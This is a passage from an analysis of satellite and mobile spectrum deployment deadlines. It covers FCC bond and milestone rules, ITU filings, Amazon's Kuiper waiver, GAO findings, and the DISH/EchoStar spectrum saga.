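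For a company with no satellites, the bond may be the largest cost of holding a claim, so it works mostly as an entry fee. A company that posts $10 million and launches one working satellite can keep its permission, though not its place in the round, until the nine-year date. Whether $10 million is enough to deter speculators depends on the value of a place in a round, which is hard to know. But the default split of spectrum ignores constellation size, so even a small system could cause considerable trouble for a rival with a multibillion-dollar constellation.

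The FCC had first proposed a bond that grew with the number of satellites. Amazon calculated that a system of 15,000 would need a $135 million bond before it could begin, or $9,000 per satellite. At that rate, a million-satellite constellation would need a $9 billion bond, which would discourage companies from exaggerating their plans. But the Commercial Space Federation, an industry group, argued that the proposal would arbitrarily punish large systems, which might use spectrum more efficiently than small ones. The FCC agreed that the bond should not influence how large a system a company chooses to build.

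There is also a safety argument against charging by the satellite. A company can cover the Earth with fewer satellites if it flies them higher, but satellites that fail in higher orbits stay up longer. TechFreedom (2026) warned the FCC that a bond based on the number of satellites might push companies towards higher orbits and increase the danger from debris. A flat bond avoids this, but it also lets a company claim 10,000 satellites instead of 1,000 without paying more up front.

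TechFreedom wanted the bond to fall in steps, halving once 10 per cent of the satellites were in orbit, because most of the risk in a constellation comes early. A company that has finished its design and launched a first batch is likely to complete the rest unless its money runs out. The reduction would also help a company that did not yet have enough satellites in orbit to earn much revenue. The satellite operator SES proposed releasing the whole bond once 50 per cent were in orbit. The FCC accepted that several formulas could work and chose a simple one.

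### When the clock starts

Part 100 lets a company apply before it has finished its orbital-debris plan, which explains how it will avoid collisions and dispose of old satellites. The FCC can give the company a conditional grant if the company certifies that the finished system will meet the debris rules. The company must submit the plan at least six months before it attaches any satellite to a rocket for launch. It may not operate any satellites until the FCC has approved the plan.

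The time allowed for deployment starts on the day of the conditional grant. Suppose the FCC issues the grant on 1 January 2029, with half of the satellites due by the end of 2034. If the company spends eighteen months on its debris plan and the FCC takes six months to review it, four years remain for launches. If the company finishes the plan in six months instead, five years remain. The company may build satellites while it writes the plan, but then it risks finding out late that the design must change.

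A company could finish its plan before applying, so that safety work didn't use up its launch period. But it might then miss that year's processing round and rank behind rivals that applied with less preparation. The conditional grant makes it easier to claim early, but any extra time the company then spends on safety leaves it less time to launch.

The FCC explained that companies might otherwise abuse conditional grants to extend their deadlines. The concern is reasonable, because if the clock started only when the agency approved the debris plan, a speculator could hold its place in a round for years by not submitting one.

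NASA objected to late debris plans, telling the FCC that designs are harder to change near the end of the process and that applicants might follow the letter of the rules but not their spirit. The FCC replied that only companies able to certify that they meet all its standard debris criteria can use the option, and that it can refuse any request. It also considers six months enough to review a plan. Amazon supported late submission, saying it would free operators to improve their designs and debris measures without fear of FCC delays.

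An operator that falls behind can ask for an extension. Amazon wanted the FCC to name the causes of delay it would accept, in particular a shortage of rockets. The agency declined because it had not consulted on the question. An operator therefore cannot be sure in advance that extra safety work would justify an extension.

### Inflated claims against stranded constellations

Much of the argument in 2026 was about the FCC's proposal to adopt the ITU's dates. Viasat, a satellite internet company, said that this would "substantially weaken" the milestones and encourage operators to apply for satellites they could not launch. It said smaller systems would then have to make room for constellations that might never exist. SpaceX also predicted more speculative applications, and more uncertainty for companies in later rounds.

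TechFreedom illustrated the problem with two invented companies, each with a licence for 100 satellites. Company A is in the 2026 round and Company B in the 2027 round. B has 50 satellites in orbit by 2032 and all 100 by 2035. A follows the ITU's timetable, launches its first satellite in 2033 and has ten by 2035. B must still protect A's whole constellation, including the 90 satellites that A has not launched. A's ten satellites also provide almost no service, because satellites in low orbit keep moving and an operator needs many of them before any one place has a steady signal. A tenth of a mobile network, by contrast, can serve a tenth of the country well.

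For systems in processing rounds, the FCC largely accepted these arguments and kept the six-year and nine-year dates. If Company A had no working satellite in 2032, it would lose its licence and $10 million. For systems outside the rounds, the FCC rejected Viasat's objection, because an operator without priority is less able to obstruct others and must pay annual fees whether it launches or not. It also refused Amazon's request to copy the ITU's penalties. A company outside a round that claims 10,000 satellites and has 100 in orbit after nine years will keep 100, not the 1,000 that the ITU would allow. Inflated claims outside the rounds are therefore riskier than Viasat expected.

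Amazon, Blue Origin and others argued instead for the ITU's dates, so that American licensees would face one timetable rather than two and have more flexibility as their systems grew. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, argued that matching dates would keep operators from losing critical spectrum. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned in *US Chamber Comment on Milestone Extensions FCC* that strict penalties at the halfway date could stop launches that companies had already paid for.

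The FCC answered this objection by replacing the cap at the six-year date with demotion. It reasoned that a company facing a cap might stop spending on a constellation that would be too small to work, and that the worst delays usually come before the first launches. A company that is nearly halfway through deployment may well be about to speed up.

SpaceX had suggested a narrower penalty in Amazon's case, which Dunstan calls "cap and defer". With 600 of 3,000 satellites in orbit, the 600 would keep their priority and only the missing 2,400 would join a later round. Under the FCC's version, the 600 lose their priority too. Amazon unsuccessfully asked the agency to let the satellites it had built by the deadline keep theirs.

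Both companies had a stake in the outcome. SpaceX benefits when rivals lose their place, and in 2025 it asked the FCC to refuse extensions in all but "extremely rare and truly unforeseeable circumstances", according to Communications Daily's *Space Interests Urge Shot Clock Use and Target FCC Rules* (2025). Amazon had to deploy 1,616 satellites by 30 July 2026 and was far behind when the agency waived the deadline in June. These interests do not make either argument wrong. Operators of geostationary satellites, for instance, asked the FCC to keep a five-year deadline that it had offered to drop for them, because without one their competitors could tie up orbital positions, and the FCC agreed to keep it.

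The largest constellations may be unable to meet the halfway date. A company with permission for a million satellites in a processing round would have to launch 500,000 in six years, or 228 every day. At 29 satellites per launch, a recent load for SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, that would take nearly eight launches a day. The US aviation regulator authorised 199 commercial launches in 2025, according to Dunstan. Larger rockets would reduce the number of launches, but a company planning on this scale might expect from the start to seek an extension.

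A deadline's effect depends on whether operators believe the FCC will enforce it. In its request, Amazon listed about 21 waivers and extensions the agency had granted. Dunstan notes that at least 15 involved geostationary satellites, whose fixed positions make it easier for other operators to plan around a delay, and that most of the rest involved only a few satellites. Dunstan argues that if the FCC is as generous with constellations of thousands of satellites, the milestones will have little force and operators will face no penalty for speculating.

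## What satellite deadlines led operators to do

A deployment deadline might lead an operator to launch too early, launch almost nothing, or hold a claim it cannot use. All three have happened, but an operator or official named a deadline or filing rule as the reason in only some of the cases. Amazon, the largest recent case, missed its deadline by a wide margin but kept its permission to build.

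### One satellite for a whole claim

The best evidence of token deployment is the ITU's public list of constellations subject to its milestones. For each filing, the list gives the number of satellites the government notified and the number deployed. It also gives four deadlines, labelled M0 to M3, counted from the end of the seven years or from 1 January 2021 if that is later. Their spacing matches the rules, so M0 appears to be the deadline for bringing the filing into use, and M1 to M3 the deployment milestones.

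The French filing for 5,538 satellites, the largest claim that rested on a single satellite, needed more than 550 in orbit by 10 August 2025. If it still had only one then, the usual penalty would cut the claim to ten.

Some of the ten claims that rested on one satellite were probably not token efforts. Two American filings and a Norwegian one each cover 1,584 satellites, the number in the first group of orbits that SpaceX filled for its Starlink service. Their seven-year deadlines all fell on 1 January 2024. SpaceX had about 5,000 satellites in orbit by then, so if the filings are its own, it reported one satellite for each because one was enough. Excluding these three filings reduces the total claimed with single satellites from 11,970 to 7,218.

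By April 2025 the list showed twelve results for the first milestone, seven of them passes. Every filing that passed had reported almost exactly the minimum.

| Filing | Government | Satellites notified | A tenth, rounded down | Satellites reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L5 (two entries) | United Kingdom | 2,692 | 269 | 279 |
| MCSAT LEO | France | 774 | 77 | 77 |
| O3B-A and O3B-B | United Kingdom | 24 each | 2 | 2 each |
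| STEAM-1 | Norway | 4,408 | 440 | 442 |
| STEAM-2 | Norway | 1,312 | 131 | 133 |

OneWeb and SpaceX had built far more satellites than they reported, even though these figures look like the gas leases with a single well. OneWeb, which made the L5 filing, had about 500 satellites in orbit when its first milestone fell in January 2023. SpaceX, which made the STEAM filings, had more than 4,000 in orbit by June 2023. The companies may have seen no reason to document the rest, or they may have been saving satellites to count towards other filings.

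Before governments agreed on the milestones, Indonesia, Papua New Guinea, Samoa and Singapore proposed that one satellite should not count towards two systems with overlapping frequencies. Their submission, published among the ITU's *Proposals for the work of the conference* (2019), also described altitude hopping. A rocket usually releases satellites below their final orbit, so an operator with filings at several altitudes could use one climbing satellite to bring each filing into use as it passed through that altitude. The four governments wanted the satellite to stay in a filed orbit for 90 days, and the 2019 conference adopted that period for the main commercial services. The submission shows that officials took altitude hopping seriously, but it does not name any operator that did it.

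### Satellites that move to keep a position

Operators of geostationary satellites have a similar opportunity. A satellite must stay at a position for 90 days to bring a filing into use. The position can then stand empty for up to three years if the government reports the suspension within six months. A satellite must then return for another 90 days. Ignoring travel time, one satellite could keep the filings for about a dozen positions valid by visiting them in turn.

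In 2015, governments adopted the ITU's Resolution 40 to address the use of one satellite to bring filings at different positions into use within a short period. When a government brings a filing into use, it must now tell the ITU if the same satellite was used to do so at another position in the previous three years. The resolution does not ban the practice, because operators also have good reasons to move satellites, such as replacing one that has failed or serving a new market.

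A dispute over a position claimed by Bermuda shows how hard it is to tell these reasons apart. In 2013 the FCC let EchoStar move EchoStar 6, a satellite it had launched in 2000, to that position, at 96.2 degrees west. Spectrum Five, which planned to use a nearby position under a later Dutch filing, challenged the decision in court, arguing that the move would harm its project by letting Bermuda secure its earlier claim. An American appeals court dismissed the case in 2014 because Spectrum Five had not shown that a ruling in its favour would remedy the harm, so the court did not decide whether an old satellite was a genuine use of the position.

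### OneWeb and SpaceX

OneWeb gave the clearest statement that an early launch helped secure the spectrum rights an operator had filed for. In February 2019 it launched six satellites on a Soyuz, a type of rocket that later carried 34 or more of them at a time. That August the company announced that the satellites had transmitted from the correct orbit for more than 90 days and had secured its spectrum rights. OneWeb would have needed a small first batch for testing anyway, so the deadline may have influenced the launch date more than the number of satellites.

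OneWeb filed for bankruptcy in March 2020 with 74 satellites in orbit, after its main investor declined to provide more money. The British government and the Indian company Bharti Global then agreed to invest $1 billion in OneWeb, whose main assets included its priority in the spectrum queue.

The early Starlink launches are better evidence of haste, but the deadlines probably had little to do with it. Reuters reported in October 2018 that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, had dismissed several Starlink managers that June after disagreements about the pace of development and testing. One of them, Rajeev Badyal, had wanted more rounds of test satellites. SpaceX launched its first 60 satellites in May 2019, fifteen months after launching its only two prototypes. About a month later it said that three of the 60 had stopped communicating. The satellites lacked the laser links between satellites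 that SpaceX planned for later versions, and the company took them out of orbit within a few years.

SpaceX could afford early failures and early replacement because it builds its satellites cheaply and launches them on its own rockets. It also learned things from a flight with 60 satellites that it might not have learned from a longer ground test. It flew the satellites low, so those that failed fell back to Earth within a few years.

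SpaceX launched faster than any of its deadlines required. The STEAM filings needed only one satellite each by June 2021, when the company had already launched well over 1,000. The FCC required half of the licensed constellation to be in orbit by March 2024, and SpaceX reached that point roughly two years early. It was more likely trying to win customers and revenue before its rivals did. Having many satellites in orbit also helps an operator in negotiations over interference, so allocation rules other than the deadlines may still have encouraged speed.

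A deadline does not always lead to even a token launch. LeoSat, a Luxembourg company that planned 78 to 108 satellites, had until January 2021 to launch one and activate a filing made by its partner Thales Alenia Space. It closed in November 2019 without launching any, because it could not raise money for a project it expected to cost about €3 billion. A single satellite would have cost a small fraction of that, but the filing would have been of little use to a company with no prospect of financing the rest.

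### China's constellations

China's two largest broadband projects are Guowang, run by a state-owned company, and Qianfan, backed by Shanghai's city government. Guowang's main filings date from September 2020 and cover nearly 13,000 satellites. They require a first satellite by September 2027 and about 1,300 by September 2029. Guowang launched its first ten satellites in December 2024. The ITU's list also includes two smaller Chinese filings. GW, for 864 satellites, needed its first by 30 January 2026, and C-SAT-LEO, for 1,728, needed its first by 11 February 2026.

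Qianfan has the worse record. Its first 18 satellites went up in August 2024 on a Long March 6A rocket, whose upper stage then broke apart at an altitude of about 800 kilometres. US Space Command counted more than 300 trackable pieces of debris. Debris at that height can stay in orbit for decades or centuries, and most of the risk falls on other operators. By March 2025 Qianfan had launched 90 satellites, and outside orbit trackers reported that more than a dozen had not reached their intended altitude.

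The race may not be to blame for all of this. A Long March 6A upper stage had also broken up in November 2022, after launching a satellite unrelated to Qianfan, so the fault came with the rocket. Satellites of a new design also often fail in the first few batches. A better sign of haste is that Qianfan's second batch flew on the same type of rocket only ten weeks after the 2024 breakup, though the engineers may have believed they had fixed the problem, or the project may have had no other rocket available.

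Qianfan then went seven months without a launch. Its backers had planned 648 satellites by the end of 2025, but it had 108 that October. An operator that was in a hurry and had enough rockets would not have stopped for so long. Chinese commentators often cite the ITU's first-come priority as a reason to build both constellations quickly. This explains why China wants them soon, but it is weak evidence that a deadline caused any particular failure.

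### Amazon's missed deadline

Amazon received its licence in July 2020 for Project Kuiper, a constellation now called Amazon Leo. The licence required Amazon to have 1,616 of the 3,232 satellites working in orbit by 30 July 2026 and the rest by 30 July 2029. In January 2026, with 180 in orbit, Amazon asked the FCC to extend the first deadline by two years or waive it.

Amazon blamed a shortage of rockets when it asked the FCC to extend its satellite deadline. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Seeks FCC Extension of Satellite Deadline, Lacks Rockets* (2026) lists the causes in the company's request, including manufacturing disruptions and the failure and grounding of new rockets. The FCC's decision, *Kuiper Systems LLC Application for Extension or Waiver of the Milestone Deadline* (2026), adds weather, technical problems and launch sites that put government missions first. Amazon also told the agency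 that launch delays had held up its two prototypes, which it needed to test before it could finalize the design and start mass production.

SpaceX opposed the request, arguing that other operators had planned on the FCC enforcing its milestones. It said that letting Amazon launch more satellites after the deadline would increase interference for the companies in an earlier processing round and discourage new entrants. It wanted the late satellites placed in a new round. According to a news story reposted on longform.social, SpaceX argued against Amazon ever getting its priority back.

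The FCC granted a waiver on 5 June 2026, when Amazon had 331 satellites in orbit. It rejected SpaceX's argument about interference because Amazon was not changing its frequencies or design. It also found that Amazon's actions had shown it intended to build, so rivals should have expected the full constellation. The agency also wanted a second American broadband service in low orbit to compete with SpaceX's. Because it chose to waive the rule, it did not decide whether the delays were unforeseeable and beyond Amazon's control, which is a condition for one kind of extension.

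The waiver came with three penalties or limits:

- Satellites not working in orbit by 30 July 2026 lose their priority until 30 March 2028, or until half of the constellation is working if that happens first. The loss ends on 30 October 2027, after fifteen months instead of twenty, if Amazon certifies that it has built enough satellites for the halfway mark and bought the launches for them.
- Amazon forfeits its surety bond if it misses the July date. It had not asked the FCC to excuse the bond, and the agency declined to do so on its own initiative. Under the formula in the old rules, the bond had reached $5 million.
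- The 2029 deadline still applies. If Amazon misses it, the FCC will limit the constellation to the satellites working on that day.

Amazon told the FCC in January that it expected to have about 700 satellites in orbit by 30 July. It had launched 396, about a quarter of the number required. The number working may have been slightly lower, because the last 29 went up on 2 July and had to climb about 180 kilometres to their final orbit. One reason for the shortfall was that a New Glenn rocket exploded on its launch pad during an engine test in late May. GeekWire reported that the accident was likely to delay launches by months at Blue Origin, which makes New Glenn and is owned by Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos.

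Amazon's next launch was not until 15 November, when a United Launch Alliance (ULA) Vulcan rocket failed and destroyed 40 satellites. It was the first mission ULA had lost since the company formed in 2006 (Popa, *‘Today, we did not meet that standard’*, 2026). *Amazon Loses 40 Satellites In Botched Vulcan Rocket Launch* (Kenney, 2026) attributes the failure to a loss of performance in a first-stage booster, though early accounts differed on which part had failed. Nine days later, a European Ariane 6 carried 36 more satellites into orbit, bringing the total to more than 400 (Jewett, *Arianespace Mission Takes Amazon Leo to More than 400 Satellites*, 2026). Adding up the satellites from each launch gives 432.

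Amazon now needs to launch 2,800 more satellites in 32 months, or about 87 a month, compared with an average of 23 a month over the previous year. The launches it has left under contract on Ariane 6, Falcon 9 and New Glenn would carry about 2,100 at current loads, so it also needs Vulcan or new contracts. *Without Vulcan, Amazon Leo's Booked Launches Can't Finish the Constellation by 2029* (Canales, 2026) similarly finds that several hundred satellites have no booked launch without Vulcan. On 3 December, Amazon (2026) announced a contract for 120 more New Glenn launches, but these will not help much with this deadline because they start in 2029 and are for the next generation of satellites.

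### Did Amazon choose not to rush?

Most of the evidence suggests that Amazon was trying to hurry and lacked rockets. It told the FCC that it had paid millions of dollars above contract prices to speed up launches and had raised its manufacturing capacity to 30 satellites a week. The Journal of Space Commerce reports that Amazon also spent more than half a billion dollars on faster manufacturing and bought 13 launches from SpaceX, its main competitor. Canales found that Amazon had built far more satellites than it had launched, which it would have had little reason to do if it was holding back to improve them.

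But Amazon's own choices partly caused the shortage. In April 2022 it bought 68 launches on Vulcan, Ariane 6 and New Glenn, none of which had yet flown. It bought no launches on SpaceX's Falcon 9, then the busiest rocket in the world, until late 2023. A pension fund that owned Amazon shares sued the board in 2023, alleging that the board had approved the launch contracts in bad faith and that hostility between Bezos and Musk might explain why it had left SpaceX out. Amazon might also have had good commercial reasons not to depend on a rival. It made the decision four years before the deadline and could not easily reverse it when the new rockets were late.

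Amazon's testing schedule does not look unusually cautious either. Amazon launched its first production satellites eighteen months after its prototypes, only three months more than SpaceX had taken. By then Badyal, who had reportedly wanted more testing when he was a manager at SpaceX, was running Amazon's project. Most of the delay came earlier, in the 38 months between the licence and the launch of the prototypes.

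Amazon's prototypes worked, and its production satellites have had no publicly reported failures on the scale of Qianfan's. The slower start may have helped, but the two companies also had different engineers, budgets and rockets. The two serious accidents, on the launch pad in May and in flight in November, happened to rockets that other companies built. Vulcan had also been grounded for months before its November flight (Keith, *Amazon Leo to Launch 40 More Broadband Satellites Nov. 13*, 2026). By then Amazon had missed its deadline, but it still had an incentive to reach the halfway mark and recover its priority.

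In February 2026, while Amazon's request was pending, the FCC licensed another 4,504 satellites for the company, which raised its total to 7,736. Fewer than 6 per cent of these are in orbit, but a company that only wanted to keep others out would hardly spend billions of dollars on satellites and launches. The FCC reasoned similarly when it found that a shortage of launches did not raise the warehousing concerns behind the milestones.

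### Why nobody has measured the effect

It is well documented that operators have secured large claims with one satellite and that OneWeb used a small launch to secure its spectrum. The waiver order records the reasons Amazon gave for being late. The claim that deadlines made any satellite less reliable is an inference, and other explanations fit the SpaceX and Qianfan cases at least as well.

Economists could measure the effect of drilling deadlines because the Haynesville Shale had many similar leases that expired on different dates. There are only a few large satellite constellations, and each has its own design, finances and access to rockets. Every operator in the affected bands came under the ITU's milestones at about the same time, so researchers have no comparison group for estimating what an operator would have launched without a deadline. Companies also rarely publish data on satellite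 failures or shortened tests.

The FCC's new two-track rules could help show how deadlines affect operators, but operators will choose their own track, and those that expect to build quickly may choose the shorter deadlines. A comparison of the two tracks would have to separate the effect of the deadline from differences between the companies. Launch dates within each constellation may be better evidence. If operators launched unusually many satellites just before a milestone, and those satellites failed more often than others of the same design, the deadline would be a likely cause.

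Amazon's launches show no such rush. It launched 65 satellites between the June waiver and the July deadline, at about the same pace as in April and May. It then launched none for more than four months, but it had few rockets available.

### What operators do when they expect a waiver

An operator has less reason to rush to meet a deadline if it expects a waiver. Suppose permission for the unlaunched part of a constellation is worth $1 billion, and launching it on time would cost $300 million more than launching it when the rockets and the design are ready. If the regulator always enforces the rule, the operator will pay the extra $300 million. If the operator thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of a waiver, its expected loss from waiting is only $200 million, so it will wait.

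An operator that expects a waiver is under less pressure to deploy hastily, which can improve quality if it uses the time for testing. But the expectation also weakens the penalty for speculating, as Dunstan warned, and so increases the temptation to hold spectrum.

The effect also depends on how the FCC decides whether to grant a waiver. It may consider whether the operator has finished its design, how many satellites it has in orbit, how much it has spent and whether it is likely to meet the final deadline. In 2023, it gave the operator Space Norway another year because of the pandemic. An operator that hopes for an extension has a reason to launch some satellites before it applies, even if it is in no hurry to launch the rest.

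Amazon's waiver still gave it some reason to hurry. The bond was too small to matter to Amazon, but each satellite not in service by the 30 July deadline lost its priority, so an extra launch in June or July let more satellites keep theirs. The old cap would have given Amazon much less reason to hurry, because it was too far behind to reach the threshold of 1,616 satellites.

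## Coverage deadlines for mobile spectrum licences

The FCC's build-out requirements for mobile licences usually count the people or land covered, rather than satellites deployed. The most prominent test of these rules involved DISH Network, a satellite television company that held mobile spectrum for more than a decade. DISH built a nationwide network to keep the spectrum, then sold most of the spectrum and abandoned the network.

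### How the FCC writes a build-out requirement

For each type of licence, the FCC decides what to measure, how many deadlines to set and how long to allow. GAO's *Spectrum Management* (2014) shows how much the rules vary. In one mobile phone band, holders of the larger licences must offer service to a third of the people in their area within five years and two-thirds within ten. A company with a nationwide licence at 220 megahertz can instead meet its deadlines by covering 750,000 square kilometres within five years and 1.5 million within ten. The holder of a fixed microwave licence, which permits a radio link between fixed points, only has to have the link working within 18 months.

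Some licences require "substantial service" instead of a percentage. The FCC defines this as service "substantially above a level of mediocre service". It sometimes gives examples, such as building a certain number of links. The vague wording leaves room for services nobody has thought of yet, but a licensee may not know whether it has done enough until the FCC responds.

The FCC relies on licensees to report their own compliance. Licensees must notify the agency within 15 days of their deadline, and those that bought their licences at auction must also submit evidence such as coverage maps, which staff review. If a licensee sends no notice, software starts cancelling its licence 30 days after the deadline. The FCC does not send teams to check what licensees have built, though it can investigate complaints.

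### What GAO found in 2014

GAO examined five of about 45 wireless services, chosen for variety, and analysed the records of 26,217 licences. Licensees had met the requirement for 75 per cent of them, and the FCC had terminated 14 per cent. Most of the others had never reached their deadline or had lost only some of their frequencies. Compliance ranged from 96 per cent for business radio systems to 19 per cent at 220 megahertz.

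A high pass rate does not show that a deadline changed licensees' behaviour. One microwave licensee told GAO that it usually builds a link within two to four months, so an 18-month limit hardly affects it. The limit did remove unused claims. The FCC assigns microwave licences first come, first served, and in 2013 a new private one cost $270. One company held 1,955 of the 2,179 terminated microwave licences in GAO's sample. GAO does not report whether the company ever intended to build, but the frequencies became available again much sooner than they would have under the ITU's seven-year limit.

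GAO also interviewed 10 licensees, nine industry associations and nine spectrum experts. Nine licensees and seven associations thought the requirements encouraged timely service. Seven licensees and six associations thought they prevented warehousing, although licensees and experts generally did not consider warehousing a major problem. The experts were split on both questions. Four licensees called the rules effective for rural service and four called them ineffective. Most experts thought the rules did not promote innovation.

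These are opinions, many from companies the rules govern, and GAO warned against generalising from them. But some describe how a deadline can reduce quality. Two licensees and three experts said companies might use older technology to deploy faster. One licensee had to consider its business plan and the FCC's requirements as two parallel tracks, which could raise costs and make its network less efficient. Another said that when the FCC is slow to answer an extension request, a company may rush construction and spend more in case the request is denied.

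GAO did not measure how often this happened, and its data cannot show what licensees would have built without deadlines. In the 39-gigahertz band, for example, every licence had at least one extension request. Licensees met the requirement on 63 per cent of the licences for which the FCC granted every request, and on none of the 345 for which it refused one or more. The refusals may have caused the failures, or the FCC may have refused companies that had little prospect of building. A convincing study would compare similar areas whose deadlines fell at different times, as economists did with gas leases. It could also test the claim by three of GAO's experts that build-out requirements lower auction prices because bidders expect to pay for an inefficient network.

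### FiberTower and Straight Path

FiberTower sold wireless links that connect mobile masts to the rest of the network. It held hundreds of licences at 24 and 39 gigahertz and had built links for only a small share of them by its deadline in June 2012. The company argued that it made no sense to build links before customers wanted them. The FCC refused to extend the deadline and terminated 689 licences. In 2015 a federal appeals court agreed with the FCC that substantial service requires some construction, but it set aside the decision on 42 licences for which FiberTower said it had built something. FiberTower settled in 2018, paying $27 million and giving up some of its licences, and AT&T bought the company.

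Straight Path held nearly a thousand licences at 28 and 39 gigahertz, and its predecessor had told the FCC that it met the build-out requirements. In 2015 an anonymous report alleged that much of the equipment did not exist. After an investigation, the FCC announced a settlement in January 2017. Straight Path agreed to pay $15 million and return 196 licences. It also agreed to either sell the rest within a year and give the government a fifth of the proceeds, or pay a further $85 million.

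Verizon agreed to buy the company for about $3.1 billion. The government's fifth came to more than $600 million, leaving shareholders roughly $2.4 billion. Holding the licences had been profitable despite the penalties, because high-frequency licences became far more valuable as the industry prepared for 5G. FiberTower, which admitted that it had not built, lost most of its licences years before their value rose.

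GAO probably counted Straight Path's false reports as successes, because it relied on the FCC's records and its data ran to September 2013, after the predecessor company had filed the reports. Several people GAO interviewed had suggested spot checks.

### DISH's moving deadline

DISH's main mobile band was 40 megahertz of spectrum near 2 gigahertz, which the FCC calls AWS-4. The band had been slow to come into use. The FCC approved eight satellite operators for it in 2001, but only two remained by 2005, according to the FCC's April *Order* (2026). DISH acquired both companies' rights in 2012. The FCC then allowed an ordinary mobile network on the ground, which made the spectrum far more useful, and added a build-out requirement. The final deadline for meeting that requirement has moved repeatedly.

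| Decision | Final deadline | What the holder had to provide |
|---|---|---|
| FCC rules, 2012 | March 2020 | Service to 70 per cent of people in each licence area |
| Waiver, 2013 | March 2021 | The same |
| DISH misses its interim deadline, 2017 | March 2020 | The same |
| Merger commitments, 2019–20 | June 2023 | 5G broadband for 70 per cent of the US population |
| DISH meets those commitments, 2023 | June 2025 | Service to 70 per cent of people in each licence area |
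| Extension, 2024 | December 2026, later June 2028 | The same, plus new commitments |
| Waiver for SpaceX, 2026 | November 2036 | Signal and speed standards across 90 per cent of each area's land |

A 2013 waiver in the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* gave DISH an eighth year to meet its final coverage deadline. DISH lost that year as a penalty for missing the interim deadline, so it was no worse off than under the original rule.

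In 2018 DISH told the FCC that it would meet the 2020 deadline with a narrowband network for the "internet of things" (devices such as sensors and meters that send small amounts of data) and upgrade to 5G later. One reason was that television stations would not finish leaving another of DISH's bands, at 600 megahertz, until at least July 2020, four months after the deadline, as Fierce Wireless' *Ergen goes to Washington to pitch 5G plans* reported. DISH also argued that building a 4G network at that point made no business sense, according to Benton's *Dish 'confident' its IoT strategy can meet FCC's build-out requirements*.

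The FCC was sceptical. In its letter *DISH Coverage and Service Construction Deadlines* (2018), it asked for details about 53 megahertz that was "apparently lying fallow". It also asked whether any base stations would only transmit, when customers could get devices, and how DISH would market the service. A network of this kind can run on a channel of about 0.2 megahertz, so DISH might have reached 70 per cent of the population while leaving nearly all of its spectrum idle.

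The question became moot when T-Mobile merged with Sprint, which left the country with three big mobile carriers. The government wanted DISH to become the fourth, so it extended DISH's deadlines. In return, DISH promised to build a 5G broadband network and gave up the right to count other services towards those deadlines.

### A network with few customers

DISH built the 5G network. In *DISH's Buildout Submission and Proposed Testing Methodology* (2023), the FCC found that the company offered 5G broadband to 70 per cent of the population and had at least 15,000 sites, using an average of at least 30 megahertz for downloads. DISH still had to prove with road tests that 70 per cent of the population could get average download speeds of 35 megabits per second. It would have been much harder to meet these conditions with a token network than to meet the original rule with one.

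Few people used the network. DISH became part of the satellite company EchoStar at the end of 2023. In May 2025 EchoStar said that its 24,000 sites offered service to more than 268 million people, according to TV Technology's *FCC Opens Review of EchoStar’s 5G, Satellite Spectrum*. At the end of 2025 it had about 7.5 million wireless subscribers, fewer than three for every hundred people covered. Even fewer relied on EchoStar's own radios, because it also bought capacity from other carriers.

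This does not prove that EchoStar built only to meet the deadline, since a new carrier has to win customers from established rivals. A post on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, argued that no reasonable person would expect EchoStar to match AT&T or Verizon within a few years. By its own account, EchoStar had also spent tens of billions of dollars, far more than a token network would cost.

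But the deadline forced DISH to build nationwide before it had many customers. The commitments applied to the country as a whole, so DISH could reach 70 per cent of the population by concentrating on cities and suburbs. In September 2024 the FCC postponed the stricter requirement for each licence area, which would have required DISH to build in more rural places. Fierce Network's *EchoStar* reported that Brendan Carr, then a commissioner, called the extension a "backroom deal".

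### The inquiry and the sales

After becoming the FCC's chairman, Carr reopened the matter on 9 May 2025 by ordering a review of the extension, following a series of petitions from SpaceX (Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Reviews EchoStar’s 2 GHz Spectrum Rights* (2025)). The FCC also opened an inquiry into EchoStar's use of the 2-gigahertz band for satellite service. SpaceX, which wanted access to that band, told the agency that EchoStar's failure to use the band had left it ripe for competitors. Two advocacy groups, Public Knowledge and the Open Technology Institute, wanted the FCC to drop the inquiry and let EchoStar expand its network. Notice & Comment criticised Carr for accusing EchoStar of warehousing spectrum without offering any meaningful statistics.

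The FCC never decided whether the accusation was right. Three weeks after Carr's letter, EchoStar withheld a $326 million interest payment, and the press reported that the company was considering bankruptcy. In August EchoStar agreed to sell spectrum to AT&T for about $23 billion, and in September it agreed to sell AWS-4 and other spectrum to SpaceX for about $17 billion. On 8 September Carr directed staff to find that EchoStar had satisfied its obligations, according to Fierce Network's *FCC ends investigation into EchoStar’s 5G build, spectrum use*. The following April the FCC closed the satellite inquiry because the band was being sold. It also confirmed that the licensee's rights were exclusive, which protected SpaceX, as the buyer, from the kind of competition SpaceX had asked the FCC to allow.

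The threat of losing the licences may have led to the sales, but so may the company's debts. In either case, holding spectrum had been lucrative. DISH had paid less than $3 billion for the two satellite companies whose rights made up most of what SpaceX bought. But the company lost heavily on its network, and EchoStar reported an operating loss of $17.7 billion for 2025, largely because it wrote off the equipment. A federal judge then released it from its commitment to run a nationwide 5G network, as Law360's *Dish Freed From 5G Network Commitment* reported. Telecompaper's *AT&T completes spectrum buy from Echostar for USD 23 billion* reported that the larger sale, to AT&T, had closed.

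Suppliers bore part of the loss. They told the FCC that EchoStar was refusing to pay for work it had needed to meet its licence conditions. EchoStar disputed this and said it had settled with hundreds of vendors. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026), which approved the sale to SpaceX, required EchoStar to put $2.4 billion into a trust for suppliers who win or settle their claims. Dish Wireless, the subsidiary that ran the network, went into bankruptcy. In September 2026 EchoStar was arguing that its subsidiaries should be able to draw on the trust (Neenan, *EchoStar Says Subsidiaries Should be Able to Draw on FCC Trust*, 2026).

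Mast owners were left with thousands of abandoned radios (Neenan, *Tower Companies Own Thousands of Abandoned Dish Radios*, 2026). One of them, American Tower, agreed in November to settle for $525 million, while Crown Castle was still pursuing $3.5 billion in unpaid leases (Neenan, *Dish to Settle With American Tower for $525 Million*, 2026). SpaceX, which ended up with most of that band, did not plan to use the network DISH had built to keep its spectrum.

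### Counting coverage or counting use

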